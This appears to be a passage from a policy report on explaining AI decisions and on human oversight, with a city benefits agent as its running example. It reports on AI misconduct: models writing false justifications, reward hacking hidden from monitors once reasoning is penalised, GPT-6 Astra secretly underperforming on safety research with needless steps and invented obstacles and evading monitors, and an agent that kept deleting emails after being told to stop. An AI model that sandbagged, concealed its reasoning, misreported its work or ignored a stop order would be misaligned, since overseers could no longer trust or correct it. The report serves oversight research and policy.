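| Detect human | It has travelled some way since it last found a person, is near an obstacle and senses heat | Moves about and flashes coloured lights, so that a person will move in front of its sensor |
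| Emergency avoid | Its corner sensors detect something close | Reverses and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | Whenever it is not sleeping | Explores and steers round obstacles |

Sleep is first on the list, but its priority starts very low and rises over time. The robot sleeps only near an obstacle, because someone could trip over it in the middle of a floor.

While the R5 robot runs, its planning software reports over WiFi which parts of the plan are starting, succeeding or failing. A program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a diagram and highlights the active parts. The reports come from the same software that chooses the robot's actions, so the highlighted parts are the ones controlling the robot.

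Wortham and colleagues tested whether this display helped strangers understand R5. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute online video of the robot moving round a pen with a researcher. Twenty-two saw only the robot, and 23 also saw an unexplained diagram of the top level of its plan. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was trying to do, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A marker who did not know which video they had seen gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total out of 6. In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot, with the display on for some periods and off for others.

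| | Online, robot only | Online, with display | In person, robot only | In person, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of their account, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Thought the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Thought they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Rating of its intelligence, out of 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display nearly doubled the accuracy of people's accounts both times. If it had no effect, gaps that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. Even so, the average account with the display scored little more than half marks. One viewer with a science or engineering degree thought R5 might be mapping the area to throw something into a bucket.

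The group had expected the display to make people less likely to describe the robot in human terms. Online, viewers who saw it were instead more likely to think that the robot was "thinking", although they did not rate it as more intelligent. The difference was smaller in person and could be due to chance. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), the first report of the online study, suggests that people assume moving about is easy and are surprised at how many separate behaviours it takes. A provider should not assume that showing how a machine works will also remind people that it is a machine.

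These experiments measured how well people understood the robot, but not how well they could control it. No participant had to notice a fault or stop the robot, and the paper treats the safety of the robot's behaviour as a separate matter. The experiments show that a live display gives people a better mental model, meaning a working idea of what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Someone with a better mental model may also step in sooner, but testing that would take a separate experiment. The paper also cites earlier work in which people gave a more transparent robot less of the credit and blame for shared work and gave the humans more, a desirable result under Bryson's argument about accountability.

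A plan also shows only what somebody wrote into it. The label "Detect human" overstates what the sensor can do, since a warm animal would trigger it too. Bryson and Theodorou allow a module in such a plan to contain a trained system, such as one that recognises faces. The display would then highlight the module whenever it ran, without showing why it had matched a particular face.

The city can still use the idea, because the rules for a benefit are already a written plan. The provider could use the language model only to read documents, and ordinary program code to compare the figures with the legal limits. The caseworker's screen could then show the rule, "income above £1,600 a month: refuse", next to the £1,900 figure and the line of the tax return it came from. Anyone who looked up that line would see that the figure was turnover, not profit. Code cannot apply a test such as "has made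 reasonable efforts to find work", so a person would still have to judge those parts of a claim.

### Explaining a trained model afterwards

Some systems score claims with a model trained on past decisions. Nobody wrote down how such a model should weigh the facts of a claim, so engineers explain its scores by calculating how its output changes with its inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Engineers use them to divide a claim's score among the facts about the claim.

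Suppose the model scores claims from 0 to 100 and the agent drafts a refusal for any score below 50. A self-employed window cleaner's claim scores 20. Two facts about the claim are unusual: the recorded income is £1,900 a month, and the payments arrive irregularly. To measure the effect of each fact, the software estimates the score the model would have given without it. It replaces the fact with values from past claims and averages the resulting scores.

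| Facts about this applicant that the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60 |
| Income only | 48 |
| Irregular payments only | 54 |
| Both | 20 |

If the software adds the income first, the score falls by 12 points, and adding the irregular payments lowers it by another 28. In the other order, the irregular payments lower it by 6 and the income by 34. The Shapley value of each fact is its average effect over the two orders, which is −23 for income and −17 for irregular payments. The two values add up to the whole fall of 40 points, which is much of the method's appeal. A dozen facts would have 479 million possible orders, so in practice the software estimates the averages.

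The arithmetic is right, but the similar size of the two shares could easily mislead the window cleaner. The claim would score 54 and pass with a typical income, but it would score 48 and still fail with a typical pattern of payments.

The shares also depend on whom the software compares the applicant with. If it compared the applicant with other self-employed people, the irregular payments would probably explain much less, even though the claim and the model were the same. Filling gaps from other people's claims also produces unrealistic applicants, such as a salaried civil servant whose pay arrives at random. The model's scores for these imaginary people affect the explanation, and a dishonest provider could exploit that.

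This applicant's worse problem is that the £1,900 is turnover. After paying for a van, fuel and equipment, the business earns £700. The explanation correctly identifies the income figure as lowering the score but doesn't show that the figure is wrong, so the applicant may conclude that they earn too much and give up.

Applicants would be better served by the figure, its source, and the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome, such as an income below £1,450. Researchers call the last of these a counterfactual explanation. There may be several such changes, and the provider chooses which one to show, but the applicant at least learns which fact to dispute.

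An assessor can check any explanation by changing the facts it presents as decisive and running the claim again. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes the same check for the reasoning that models write. Researchers alter the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning, and count the reasoning as faithful only if the model's behaviour on both versions matches what the reasoning implied. The agent's answer to a caseworker's "why did you refuse this?" needs the same check, because the model writes that answer after the decision.

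### Testing a language model's written reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. For example, it might write, "The return shows £1,900 a month and the limit is £1,600, so the claim fails." Each word the model writes becomes input for the next, so the text can help to produce the answer. But each word also results from billions of calculations that nobody reads, and the answer may depend on factors in those calculations that the text never mentions. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reports what actually produced the model's behaviour.

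Nobody can directly compare a model's stated reasoning with the true cause of its answer, so the tests are indirect. In April 2025 Anthropic gave two models exam questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

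The city could run a version of this test by adding a note to some claim files saying that an earlier caseworker expected to refuse the claim. If the note changes the drafts and the reasoning never mentions it, caseworkers cannot rely on the reasoning to reveal such influences.

But reasoning that does not mention a hint is not necessarily unfaithful. In a July 2026 paper that Exame also describes, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

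Other researchers cut the reasoning text short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, then check whether the answer changes, as *Lie to Me* (2026) explains. If the answer stays the same without the last few paragraphs, the system probably didn't need them to reach it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that found the influence of further text fading from about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through.

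*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a test closer to what a caseworker needs. A second model reads a question along with the first model's answer and reasoning, then predicts how the first model will answer a similar question with some details changed. The score is the share of correct predictions. A caseworker who has read the reasoning behind one refusal similarly wants to know how the agent will treat the next applicant. These methods measure different things, so a provider's claim that its model is "mostly faithful" means little unless the provider names the test.

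An overseer looking for misconduct may not need a full account of a system's reasoning. It may be enough that a reader can tell from the text whether a particular thing happened, such as the agent inventing a document. Researchers call this property monitorability. One measure of it multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

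A system's reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful, and it can appear faithful while leaving out the one factor a monitor needs, so *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) calls for evidence of both.

### The case for preserving written reasoning

The best-known evidence that written reasoning helps monitors comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They had one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, while it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o looked for reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. They found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o was the weaker model,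 which is encouraging because overseers will often have weaker tools than the systems they watch. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in also depended on written reasoning for evidence about the agents' motives.

Penalising a model's written reasoning can make its bad behaviour harder to detect, though developers who monitor that reasoning will be tempted to do it. Google reported an example in October 2026, in the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without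 mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent at the end.

Someone who counted only the open admissions would have thought the training was working. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very likely caused the change.

A penalty on final answers may have a similar effect. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which penalising a model for mentioning a kind of cheating in its answer also removed the subject from its reasoning. If this holds for larger systems, a provider that trains its chatbot never to raise an awkward topic with customers could also stop seeing that topic in the logs of the chatbot's reasoning.

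Google says that it avoids training directly against its monitors, and it has urged the rest of the industry to keep reasoning readable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google counts this kind of monitoring among its most effective techniques. Companies also have a financial reason to shorten a model's reasoning, because they pay for every word it writes. Training for shorter reasoning does not always make it less faithful or harder to monitor, so a buyer should ask for test results after each such change instead of assuming that it did harm.

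### When the reasoning looks innocent

Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. OpenAI gave an internal example in November 2026. Its GPT-6 Astra model, released two months earlier, had sometimes done poor work on safety research without telling the researchers. It added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist.

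In most of these sessions, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

To measure the problem, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. The two versions differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which presented the work either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

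The reasoning did contain a faint warning. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese account of the report, gives the gap that remained as OpenAI left out more and more sessions:

| Sessions left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

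A monitor that searched for brief doubts would therefore have found most of the problem, but it would also have flagged a great deal of ordinary work. In employees' everyday use, the reasoning contained ethical doubt in 7.9 per cent of safety-related tasks and a decision to silently withhold help in 0.25 per cent of requests. Flagging every doubt would send reviewers about thirty times as many cases as flagging only those decisions.

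OpenAI thinks that excessive caution is the simplest explanation, and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but it cannot rule out motives that never appeared in the reasoning. Researchers first became suspicious because of the results, when one project stalled for days with Astra and then moved quickly with another model. The benefits office can run a similar check at little expense by having a caseworker decide a sample of claims without seeing the agent's drafts, then comparing the decisions.

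Models are also gaining control over what they write. But in March 2026, most models could not reliably follow simple instructions about their own reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noted the slip, and then used it four more times. OpenAI welcomed the result because a model that cannot control its reasoning can hardly disguise it.

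That reassurance lasted about six months. GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions far more often than its predecessors, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI also says that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than the earlier model, and it treats monitoring as a layer of protection behind good training. In August, OpenAI had paused some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor the models, according to Bensinger's *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2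 Astra and Sol*.

Seeing a model's written reasoning can even make a monitor worse at catching violations. In a simulated security exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations that GPT-6 Astra had committed. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full written reasoning. Exame points out that OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the decline. A plausible rationale may have persuaded the monitor. The Institute also warns that models from one family can share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the Institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and the Institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

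One unexplained simulation does not outweigh the work of Baker and colleagues, and Exame mentions other tests in which the reasoning revealed problems that the actions did not. Together, the results suggest treating written reasoning as evidence of misconduct but not of good conduct. A plan to invent a document, for example, is an excellent lead, but when the reasoning seems conscientious, an investigator still has to check the agent's work.

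Good results in a test may also not carry over to ordinary use. In a November study by OpenAI, six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 4.6 to 23.5 per cent. The city's own tests should therefore look as much like real claims as possible.

### What interpretability research adds

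Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations directly, so their evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each stage of its work. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect a property from these numbers, such as whether the model is heading towards a refusal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that studies with probes have found that models often reach an answer early and that much of the reasoning after that point is for show.

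A probe might help engineers locate the cause of the self-employment fault, which an explanation of the final draft would not do. The developer could record activations while the model read several hundred tax returns, and train a probe to tell whether the model was treating a figure as turnover or as profit. If the probe showed that the model distinguished the two correctly, engineers would look for the mistake in a later step. If it showed no distinction, they would suspect the model's training.

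A probe can pick up information that the model holds but never uses, so researchers must also alter the activations and see whether the model's answer changes. A probe also detects only what researchers thought to look for, and it may fail on claims unlike those in its training examples.

Companies already use some of these methods. Google includes probes among the filters it runs while Gemini 4 Argon is in use, and OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to relying on visible reasoning. A public buyer can seldom run such checks itself because they require access to the model's internals. If the benefits agent's provider rents the model from another company, it may not have that access either, and the city would then have to rely on the developer's results or on an outside evaluator to whom the developer gives access.

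### What a policymaker can require

Nobody can yet give a complete account of why a language model acted as it did, so a law can't usefully demand one. Legislators and public buyers can instead require evidence suited to the kind of system and a way to check that evidence.

| Part of the system | What to require | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written as program code | The caseworker sees the rule, the figures and the source of each figure | Trace a sample of figures back to the documents |
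| A trained scoring model | The provider names its explanation method and comparison group, and applicants receive the figures used and a change that would reverse the outcome | Change the facts that the explanation presents as decisive and run the claim again |
| A language model's written reasoning | The provider keeps it with the log and reports tests of faithfulness and monitorability for each version | Plant hints and known faults in realistic claims |
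| The training of the language model | The developer discloses any reward or penalty that reached the written reasoning, including by accident | Compare test results from before and after the later stages of training |

Developers do not yet report enough to fill in the last two rows. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure and present them differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety framework reports. Outsiders can do some of the testing, as Mayne and colleagues did with 18 leading models. A regulator could adopt a common test of that kind so that buyers could compare developers' figures. It should also let evaluators choose which model reads the reasoning, given the Institute's experience.

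If lawmakers also required written reasoning to be suitable for the public to read, or free of improper remarks, companies would have a strong reason to train models to write presentable reasoning, with much the same result as Google's accidental penalty. It would be safer to keep the raw text for monitors and investigators, under the confidentiality rules that already protect logs, and to give applicants a separate explanation that staff can check against the file.

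Before the agent goes live, the city can also plant known faults in a batch of old claims and have the provider's monitoring software search for them twice, first with only the record of actions and then with the written reasoning as well. If the software misses more faults with the reasoning, the provider should set it to judge the actions first. Either way, the city will know roughly what share of faults the software misses, which it can use to decide how many drafts caseworkers must check from the original documents.

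## Giving overseers the power to act and testing that they can

A caseworker may see from the agent's written reasoning that it has mistaken a window cleaner's turnover for profit. To correct the error, the caseworker needs the authority to change the draft, and enough time and training to find the right figure in the tax return. The correction must then reach the decision letter. Liu and Xu give a medical example in which a doctor disputes a system's diagnosis. The system must accept the doctor's revision, and the revised diagnosis must take effect. A benefits office can fail to notice that a correction hasn't taken effect, for instance if an overnight update overwrites it with the agent's income figure.

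Stopping a system raises the same problem with less time to spare. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and carried on after being told to stop. The researcher could see what was going wrong but could not control the agent with typed instructions. OpenAI's staff had the opposite problem in June 2026. They could have halted the cybersecurity test but had no rule for when to do so.

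### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the deployer can interpret its output, and to supply clear instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. Once the benefits agent's provider knows that the agent misreads self-employed people's income, it should disclose this in the instructions.

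Article 14 is about the overseers themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. These must enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
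- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 does not mention review time, so an office could satisfy all five items and still give each caseworker ninety seconds per draft. The Article requires a second person to check the result only for remote biometric identification, and the law can waive that requirement for police and border work.

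The item on automation bias is especially weak, because people who know about a bias may still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls much of this context, including the caseload and how managers react when somebody overrides the agent. Article 26 does require the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A buyer can make "support" specific by writing a maximum daily caseload into the plan for the system.

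Until Article 26 applies, the Act's only training duty is a general one about AI literacy, which lawmakers weakened in 2026. Organisations used to have to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. They now have to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual, according to new text quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

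| Article | Duty | Applies to benefits systems from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider explains the system to the deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | The provider makes oversight possible | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The deployer appoints capable overseers | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer explains decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, though a deployer could dispute this |

The exemption for systems already in service applies to the first three dates and could last until 2030 for a public authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must seriously affect them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

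Article 86 seems to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. It is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays only three sections of Chapter III. But one of those sections contains the rule that makes systems like the benefits agent high-risk. A city could therefore argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 until that rule applies, and an applicant could answer that the Article refers directly to the list of systems in Annex III. The city would be wise to give the explanations now, since it has to give reasons for a refusal anyway.

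The right to an explanation under Article 86 doesn't empower anyone to reverse a decision, so applicants must rely on national law to get one reversed. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must at least enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Data protection law gives the city another reason to make sure its caseworkers review the agent's drafts instead of just signing them. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when the lender who receives it relies heavily on it. If caseworkers approve nearly everything the agent drafts, a lawyer could argue that the agent is deciding the claims and that the stricter safeguards for automated decisions apply.

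### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Bryson and Theodorou cite a 2003 experiment in which, as they describe it, people adjusted their trust when they could see how accurate a program was on each image. The paper reporting the experiment, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), emphasises less reassuring findings. In three studies, students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture, while an automated aid gave its own opinion. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

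The explanation kept people from abandoning a good aid, but it also led them to rely on aids that did not deserve it. This is good evidence that explanations change how much people rely on a machine. However, it counts against the claim that transparency leads people to rely on a machine only as much as its quality warrants.

A flight-simulator experiment fits Bryson and Theodorou's description better. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports on two groups of 15 flying instructors who each made 28 landing approaches with an aid that advised them about icing. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other also saw its continually updated confidence in each judgement. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a first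 response that was not working. These pilots could see when to doubt the aid in a particular case, which they could not have learned from a general account of its weaknesses. Confidence figures help only if they are accurate, so the city would have to check that drafts marked "90 per cent sure" are right about nine times in ten.

Later experiments tested explanations of individual outputs, with mostly disappointing results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school entrance test questions, among other tasks, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

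In the experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had more on the screen to take in. This matters for interpreting the R5 robot experiments, where a live display improved people's understanding of a machine, because people can understand a system better and still catch fewer of its errors.

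Professionals have this problem too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians also saw assessments from an AI system, which the researchers had sometimes deliberately biased, for instance to report pneumonia in anyone over a certain age. The system's explanations were images marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. When the system was biased, the marks fell on areas with little bearing on the disease.

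| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy, compared with 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI system | 2.9 points higher |
| Ordinary AI system with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased AI system | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased AI system with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the bias, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Most clinicians were shown the clue to the fault and still followed the system.

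Experience and training help somewhat. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent for inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors after 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received sound advice from a language model scored 84.9 per cent, while those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. A shorter course, such as an afternoon's training for a city's caseworkers, would probably help less.

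In some experiments, explanations did reduce overreliance on AI. In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI system's help (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*). When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer quick to check, people followed the system's wrong answers less often. The researchers reason that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that many explanations take as much effort to check as doing the task itself.

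This helps explain much of the other evidence. A paragraph of fluent reasoning about a refusal takes effort to verify, and a caseworker with forty more drafts to read will probably let it pass. The same caseworker can check the tax return in seconds if the relevant line is highlighted. Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose the caseworkers' screen.

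### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Caseworkers judge finished drafts, but people who use agents often have to approve actions as they come up. In August 2026, Yan ran an experiment with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks the participant had set, and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every request described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved.

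One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information.

| | Approved every action | AI reviewer first | Own rules |
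|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved, when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who saw everything therefore approved two in five of the actions they had not asked for, taking about eight seconds over each decision. Some of these approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But the group also approved 32 per cent of the other unrequested actions, and 12 of the 34 let the assistant read their private messages.

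The participants reported high control in all three groups, so an office cannot find out whether its overseers have control by asking them.

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then usually saying yes. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered. The comparison between groups is a little weaker than it looks, since Yan recruited extra people for the third group after random assignment had ended. But the contrast between "ask" and "never" is useful to the city, whose agent should be unable to close a claim or write to an employer even if someone hurriedly approves it.

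Such limits also depend on reliable software. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted software tools into these categories from their descriptions. In a simulation, 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped got through. For the few actions that matter most, the provider should withhold access altogether, the older remedy of control by design.

Heavier users of agents have had similar experiences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and finds that inadequate review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a short command that runs a script but not what the script would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software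 practitioners, concludes that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. It suggests that requests should show the important actions, anything unexpected, and whether the user could undo the result. It also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. A manager who sees that caseworkers sign 98 per cent of drafts unchanged should therefore not assume that the agent's drafts are good.

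According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it with floods of requests or harmless-looking summaries. The document also cites Anthropic's measurements, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. This may be a sensible way to divide attention, because a person who rarely has to approve anything can watch for when to step in, provided that an interruption actually stops the agent.

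### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green concludes that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial systems. An agency that would hesitate to let an algorithm refuse benefits may go ahead because a person signs the letter. The vendor can then say that the tool only advises, and the agency can hold the caseworker responsible.

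Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution, rather than fully automating decisions. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then democratically review and approve that justification.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close a valve had been sent, but the operators took it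 to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the early blame nevertheless fell on them.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits the pattern closely. An Uber test car driving itself hit her as she crossed the road. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone. In 2019 prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Records of what the car had perceived were available soon after the crash, as Bryson and Theodorou would want, and they made the failure clear. But the people who had designed the driver's job did not have to answer for it in a criminal court.

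American accident investigators named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators among the contributing causes. This is compatible with Elish's argument, since an operator can be at fault and still take some of the blame that belongs to others. The remedy is to hold the company liable for the working conditions as well. For the city, this would mean that if a caseworker signs a wrong refusal at the end of a day of two hundred drafts, somebody should ask who set that workload before disciplining the caseworker.

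Green's first claim has a good counterexample from a public agency. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screen calls about child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault, which nobody had noticed at the time, had caused the county's risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, and could form their own view.

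Human oversight can work, then, and it did where the overseers had independent information and were used to making the decision themselves. A caseworker who sees only the agent's summary has neither advantage, and even one who has the documents will lose the habit of deciding over time. The evidence doesn't justify abandoning human review, because applicants would be worse off wherever review works. It does support Green's demand that the agency prove its case first. His remedy has a weakness, since councillors who must approve a system may know less about it than the caseworkers do and be just as inclined to accept the vendor's word. Figures from a trial would put them in a better position to decide. According to a letter in *Maintaining Control Over AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, when the US Congress first authorised electronic surveillance in criminal investigations,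 it also required detailed annual reports on how effective the surveillance was, and these reports were still useful fifty years later.

### What a flag can achieve in the benefits office

Suppose the city's monitoring software flags doubtful drafts for a proper check, and caseworkers sign the others after a quick look. The following figures are illustrative.

The agent writes 1,000 drafts a day, of which 50 are wrong. The software flags 40 of the wrong drafts (80 per cent) and 95 of the 950 correct ones (10 per cent). Caseworkers therefore receive 135 flagged drafts, of which only 40, or about three in ten, contain an error. If they correct half of those 40, the office fixes 20 of the day's 50 errors. Caseworkers leave the other 20 flagged errors uncorrected, and the software never flags the remaining 10.

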